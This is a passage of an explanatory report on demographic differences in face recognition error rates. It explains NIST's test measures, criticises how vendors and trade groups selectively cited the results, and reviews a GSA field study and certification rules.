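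FPIRᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ ≈ Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ

The approximation holds when the individual terms are small. In NIST's toy example, the database has 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match women at a rate of 1 in 100,000, men falsely match men at 1 in 10 million, and there are no false matches between women and men. The approximate false alarm rate is 20% for women (18% by the exact formula) and 0.8% for men. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men pass the camera, the operator should expect about 200 false alarms for women and 8 for men, even though women are a minority in the database.

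NIST points out that false match rates for fingerprints and irises, unlike those for faces, are generally thought to depend little on demographic group, so a person's chance of a false alarm depends mainly on the size of the database rather than on who is in it.

The model fails for the minority of algorithms that search in other ways. Some adjust each score using the other scores from the same search. Others organise the database into an index or a graph and compare the photo with only part of it. NIST says that holding an algorithm's false positive rate steady as the database grows also reduces the differences between groups. The 1:1 table would make such an algorithm look worse in a search than it is.

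### What the search tests found

The search test uses a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photos of about 350,000 adults. NIST searches it with about 858,000 better-quality photos from visa-type applications. The eight groups are men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. At the threshold used, the false positive rate for Eastern European women is 0.002, or 1 in 500. Each row of the results lists Max/GeoMean, the Gini coefficient and the eight groups' rates.

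In his talk, Grother picked out an algorithm with a false positive rate of about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Across the 38 algorithms in his chart, searches for East Asian women returned a different East Asian woman at a median rate of about 8%, or 1 in 13, so the one he picked was not an outlier. The best algorithm on this measure had a rate of about 1 in 1,600 and the worst about 40%.

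Part of this gap comes from the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group gives more chances for a false match. For one algorithm in NIST's guide to the results, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Dividing each rate by the number of people from that group in the database changes these ratios to roughly 60 and 50. The algorithm was almost as poor at telling West African women apart as it was with East Asian women, and most of the tenfold difference between their false positive rates came from the makeup of the database.

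NIST publishes adjusted figures of this kind as an "implied false match rate". It warns that the unadjusted rates do not apply to other databases, though they are useful for comparing algorithms on this one. For another algorithm in the same guide, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women, despite the uneven database.

False positive rates in searches also differ by sex. In NIST's 2022 slides, the threshold that gave men aged 30 to 45 a false positive rate of 0.1% gave women of the same age a rate of 0.88%.

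The harm these gaps do depends on how many of the people a system checks are missing from its database. At a boarding gate, nearly every passenger is on the flight's list, so there are few chances for a false positive, and the airline bears much of the burden of a mistake. When a stadium checks tens of thousands of visitors a day against a watchlist, almost none of them are on it, and NIST says a false positive differential there harms bystanders.

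## How vendors and buyers have used the figures

By February 2020, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, had published *The Critics Were Wrong*, and the Security Industry Association, a trade group, had published *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. Both organisations were sympathetic to the industry, and both stressed that the most accurate algorithms in the 2019 report had "undetectable" differences between demographic groups.

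### What NIST called undetectable

NIST had used that word only for the false positives of some search algorithms, which it had tested on 1.6 million US mugshots. Price (2019) reproduced the agency's summary in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*. The summary gave the industry some support because NIST found that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. NIST also reported there that false positive rates in searches were higher for African American women.

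ITIF described demographic differences in the most accurate search algorithms in general as "undetectable". It picked the 20 algorithms with the fewest false negatives in an earlier NIST test and found data by race and sex for ten of them. But it also reported that at least six of those ten had a higher false positive rate for black men than for white men at one threshold and a lower rate at another. Those differences were detectable, and they do not cancel out in use, because an operator has to choose one threshold.

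ITIF's case for verification algorithms was weaker. It chose 17 from the top of NIST's accuracy ranking, which is based on false non-matches, so an algorithm could be included even if its false match rates varied widely between groups. One of the 17 was imperial-002, which had a 200-fold gap in false match rates between Somali and Polish men. ITIF's leading example was about false negatives, where NIST had found only small gaps.

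To compare false positives, ITIF used mugshots and a threshold that gave white men a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. At that threshold, more than half of the 17 algorithms had rates of 3 in 10,000 or lower for black men, Asian men and white women. ITIF left black and Asian women out of that comparison but did mention them at a stricter threshold, where several algorithms had rates of up to 3 in 100,000 for one group or the other, compared with 1 in 100,000 for white men.

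The Security Industry Association conceded that most of the algorithms had relatively high false positive rates for some groups. Its main defence was that the rates were low in absolute terms. In one of its examples, an algorithm had a false match rate of 0.1% for black women, ten times the rate for white men. It also noted that nearly all the rates in the comparisons between countries were below 1%, except for Somalia. But 1% is a very high false match rate for a system with a target of 1 in 33,000.

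The association added that small databases limit false positives, and gave the example of a flight with 250 passengers. Suppose a woman who is not on the passenger list tries to board, and everyone on the list belongs to her demographic group. With a false match rate of 0.1%, the formula for N separate comparisons gives her a 22% chance of matching somebody. At 0.01%, the white men's rate, the chance is 2.5%, and at 1% it is 92%. Real passenger lists are mixed, which lowers all three figures, but the differential can still cause harm even with a database this small.

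The association wrote that US police had used face recognition for more than a decade without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest. By March 2026, however, there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

Grother was less reassuring than the trade group. Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar* reported in April 2021 that he thought all algorithms had demographic differentials. A leading algorithm from NTechLab, one of the developers on ITIF's list, had a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000 for Europeans, 1 in 1,000 for Nigerians and 1 in 500 for Koreans.

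### Corsight's two results

Before NIST published summary measures, vendors who wanted to advertise fairness made their own comparisons. The developer Corsight AI reported 10% more false positives for black men than for white men, against an average of 130% more for 30 leading algorithms, according to International Security Journal's *Corsight AI cuts bias in its facial recognition technology*. The American developer Paravision said its false non-match rate was below 0.65% in every group tested, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision tops Western facial recognition providers in NIST FRVT 1:1*.

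On 21 July 2022, nine days after the date NIST gives for its Part 8 draft, Corsight AI (2022) announced that it had ranked top in "NIST bias testing". It said its false match rates for black men and women were now identical to those for white men and women. However, Biometric Update noted that Corsight's algorithm had a Max/GeoMean of 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches in NIST's results that month.

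Both results can be true because they cover different groups. Corsight compared two races, while Max/GeoMean covers every region, age band and sex that NIST tests. Corsight's wording also allows for a gap between the sexes, as long as it is the same for both races. Suppose that black men and white men each have 2 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, black women and white women each have 6, and a fifth group has 150. Corsight's statement would be correct, yet Max/GeoMean would be about 20. The two results may not come from the same photographs, since the mugshots are the only NIST photographs that record race.

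The announcement did not mention that the worst-off group's false match rate was about 21 times the typical rate. If the typical rate were 1 in 10,000, the worst would be about 1 in 485. Corsight also did not rank first on NIST's preferred measure, where the lowest score for false matches was slightly over 6. Its score of 1.01 for false non-matches was close to perfect, but almost every algorithm scored below 2. The company's chief privacy officer, Tony Porter, did say that it did not regard bias as "solved".

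### Choosing a column

Vendors can rank first in NIST's table on any of several measures. In September 2022, IDEMIA (2022) said that it ranked first for "fairness" in false match rates among the 100 most accurate algorithms, with more than twice the fairness of the top 20. It did not name the measure, and "twice the fairness" means little without one, because halving a Gini coefficient is different from halving Max/GeoMean.

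In June 2024, Paravision's *A Critical Choice* used the column for the worst group's false match rate to compare the company's algorithm with the rest of the 25 algorithms that had the lowest overall false non-match rates. Five of the 25 are below.

| Algorithm | Overall false non-match rate | Worst group's false match rate | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| paravision_013 | 0.19% | 1 in 1,160 | Eastern European males aged 12 to 20 |
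| toshiba_008 | 0.17% | 1 in 230 | West African women over 65 |
| idemia_010 | 0.17% | 1 in 69 | West African women over 65 |
| recognito_001 | 0.13% | 1 in 53 | West African women over 65 |
| intema_001 | 0.15% | 1 in 48 | West African women over 65 |

West African women over 65 were the worst-off group for every algorithm except Paravision's. The 25 algorithms have similar false non-match rates, but their worst false match rates differ by up to a factor of 24. IDEMIA's algorithm ranked 21st, although it may not be the version the company praised in 2022.

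Paravision's choice of column is defensible. A group's false match rate directly measures how exposed that group is, and an algorithm can't improve its worst rate by doing badly for more groups, as it can with Max/GeoMean. But the choice also suited the company, because its algorithm had no false matches for its best group. Paravision presented this as a strength, but a zero rate leaves both max/min and Max/GeoMean undefined. Another vendor had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.38. Paravision objected that this vendor's error rates were much higher than its own, which is a fair warning against relying on the Gini coefficient alone.

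Even Paravision's worst rate was about 29 times the nominal 1 in 33,000. The company advised financial institutions to ask suppliers which group had the worst false match rate and what that rate was. This is a good question, though Paravision itself had the best result on that measure. Its accuracy page, *Proven accuracy across the product suite*, still cites the June 2024 result beside awards from 2025, although NIST has since updated the table.

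### What NIST says its tests are for

In the slides for his June 2026 talk, Grother shortened NIST's caution about certification and procurement to "! Certification" and "! Procurement". The exclamation mark evidently means "not", as it does in programming.

NIST's formal wording is narrower and mostly concerns endorsement. Its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) requires developers who quote their results from the search test to add that these "do not constitute an endorsement" of any product or company. The agreement also states that NIST owes participants no special consideration on future contracts and that a submitted algorithm need not be commercially available. NIST's verification report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), says that the products it names are not necessarily the best available for the purpose.

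These terms leave buyers to decide whether a tested algorithm suits the job, though they do not forbid using the results. NIST had not gone as far as Porter, who said that "according to NIST" Corsight's software could deliver fairness. NIST's demographics page says only that the relative importance of the two errors depends heavily on the application.

### A test of whole systems

A buyer usually needs a complete product, with a camera interface and checks against fraud, and an algorithm's error rate may be a poor predictor of how often the product turns people away. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, tested this with five commercial products for checking identity remotely. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

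Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people completed the test. Each used their own phone to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each of the five products, in random order. They did not learn whether they had passed. The team gave the products animal names and counted how often each one rejected a genuine person. It then used the bootstrap to estimate how far a group's rate might differ from the product's average by chance.

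| Product | People rejected | Margin for groups, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black, and people with the darkest skin tones (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

Fatima and colleagues called a product equitable if every group stayed within the margin. A wide margin makes this test lenient: Badger could have rejected 22% of one group, against 14.3% overall, and still passed. The group with the darskest skin had only 576 people, and its rejection rate was close to the upper limit for Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog. A larger sample might have shown clear differences for some of these products. Hedgehog kept every group within its margin but rejected more than half of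 all people.

The best product's rejection rate was more than 50 times the false non-match rates in Paravision's list, even though three of the five products used algorithms that NIST had tested. The comparison is rough because the thresholds and photographs differed. A product could also reject someone at any step, including the photo of the card, the check that the card was genuine and the check for a live person. The team had not yet separated these causes, so the study does not show how much of Dingo's differential came from face recognition.

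The results leave out people who gave up partway, and they may have found the technology harder to use. The results also leave out fraudulent attempts that succeeded, so the study provides no evidence on false matches.

### Rules and certification

*FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sets the clearest numerical limit for separate groups. Its publisher, the FIDO Alliance, is an industry body that develops ways to sign in without passwords. It certifies biometric components of devices and, since 2024, software that compares a selfie with an identity document. Vendors may opt for an extra evaluation with at least 245 test subjects, in which the false reject rate must be below 6% for each of three age groups, two genders and three bands of skin tone.

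This is a ceiling on each group's rate, so it does not limit the gap between groups. A product that rejected 0.5% of one group and 5.5% of another would pass, despite an elevenfold difference. The evaluation does not cover false accepts by group. A test that small could hardly measure them, because a group of 50 people provides only 1,225 distinct pairs. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, those pairs would produce about 0.12 false matches on average.

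The FIDO Alliance took its method from ISO/IEC 19795-10. It noted that the standard offers several options, and chose to compare groups with a fixed benchmark because its groups were small. This approach is closer to Öztürk and colleagues' looser reading of the standard than to NIST's reading.

The main document for US federal agencies is NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, which they have had to follow since 2019. NIST's draft of the fourth revision tightened the required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The draft also included guidance on evaluating performance for different demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *More nuanced biometrics test guidance and new vouching roles tipped for NIST*.

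A system can meet an overall limit on false matches even if its rate for one group is much higher than for others. If nine equally large groups had a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and a tenth group of the same size had a rate of 1 in 1,100, the average would still be about 1 in 10,000. NIST issued the final revision of its digital identity guidelines in 2025, and the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against them, has since published criteria for the revision, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

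In a 2025 test of remote identity checks, the Department of Homeland Security set a stricter goal of a false match rate below 0.01% against impostors demographically similar to the person they claimed to be. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* reports that no other vendor met it. The goal addresses the problem that pairing people at random makes false match rates look lower, but it was a test target, not a condition of purchase.

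Fatima and colleagues cited M-24-10, a 2024 White House memo on government use of AI, in support of testing identity systems in real conditions. The White House replaced that memo in April 2025.

### Influence on buyers

NIST's figures have clearly influenced how vendors advertise, since Paravision built a sales argument on one column of the table. There is much less evidence that they have changed what anyone buys. In 2020 the Security Industry Association pointed out that suppliers to the FBI and to US Customs and Border Protection were among the companies with undetectable false positive differentials in searches. But these companies were already suppliers when the association wrote, two months after the report, so their contracts don't show that the report influenced the agencies' choice.

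None of the buyers or certifiers described here made Max/GeoMean, the Gini coefficient or another Part 8 summary measure a condition of purchase or approval. The FIDO Alliance knew the options in the international standard but preferred a fixed ceiling. The researchers on the GSA study reviewed the Gini-based measure and the ratio to the geometric mean before choosing statistical margins. Both were measuring false rejections among a few hundred or a few thousand people, and Max/GeoMean is of little use for that.

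The strongest sanction was against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which was already using face recognition in its stores. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US regulators banned the company from using it there for five years, citing higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.
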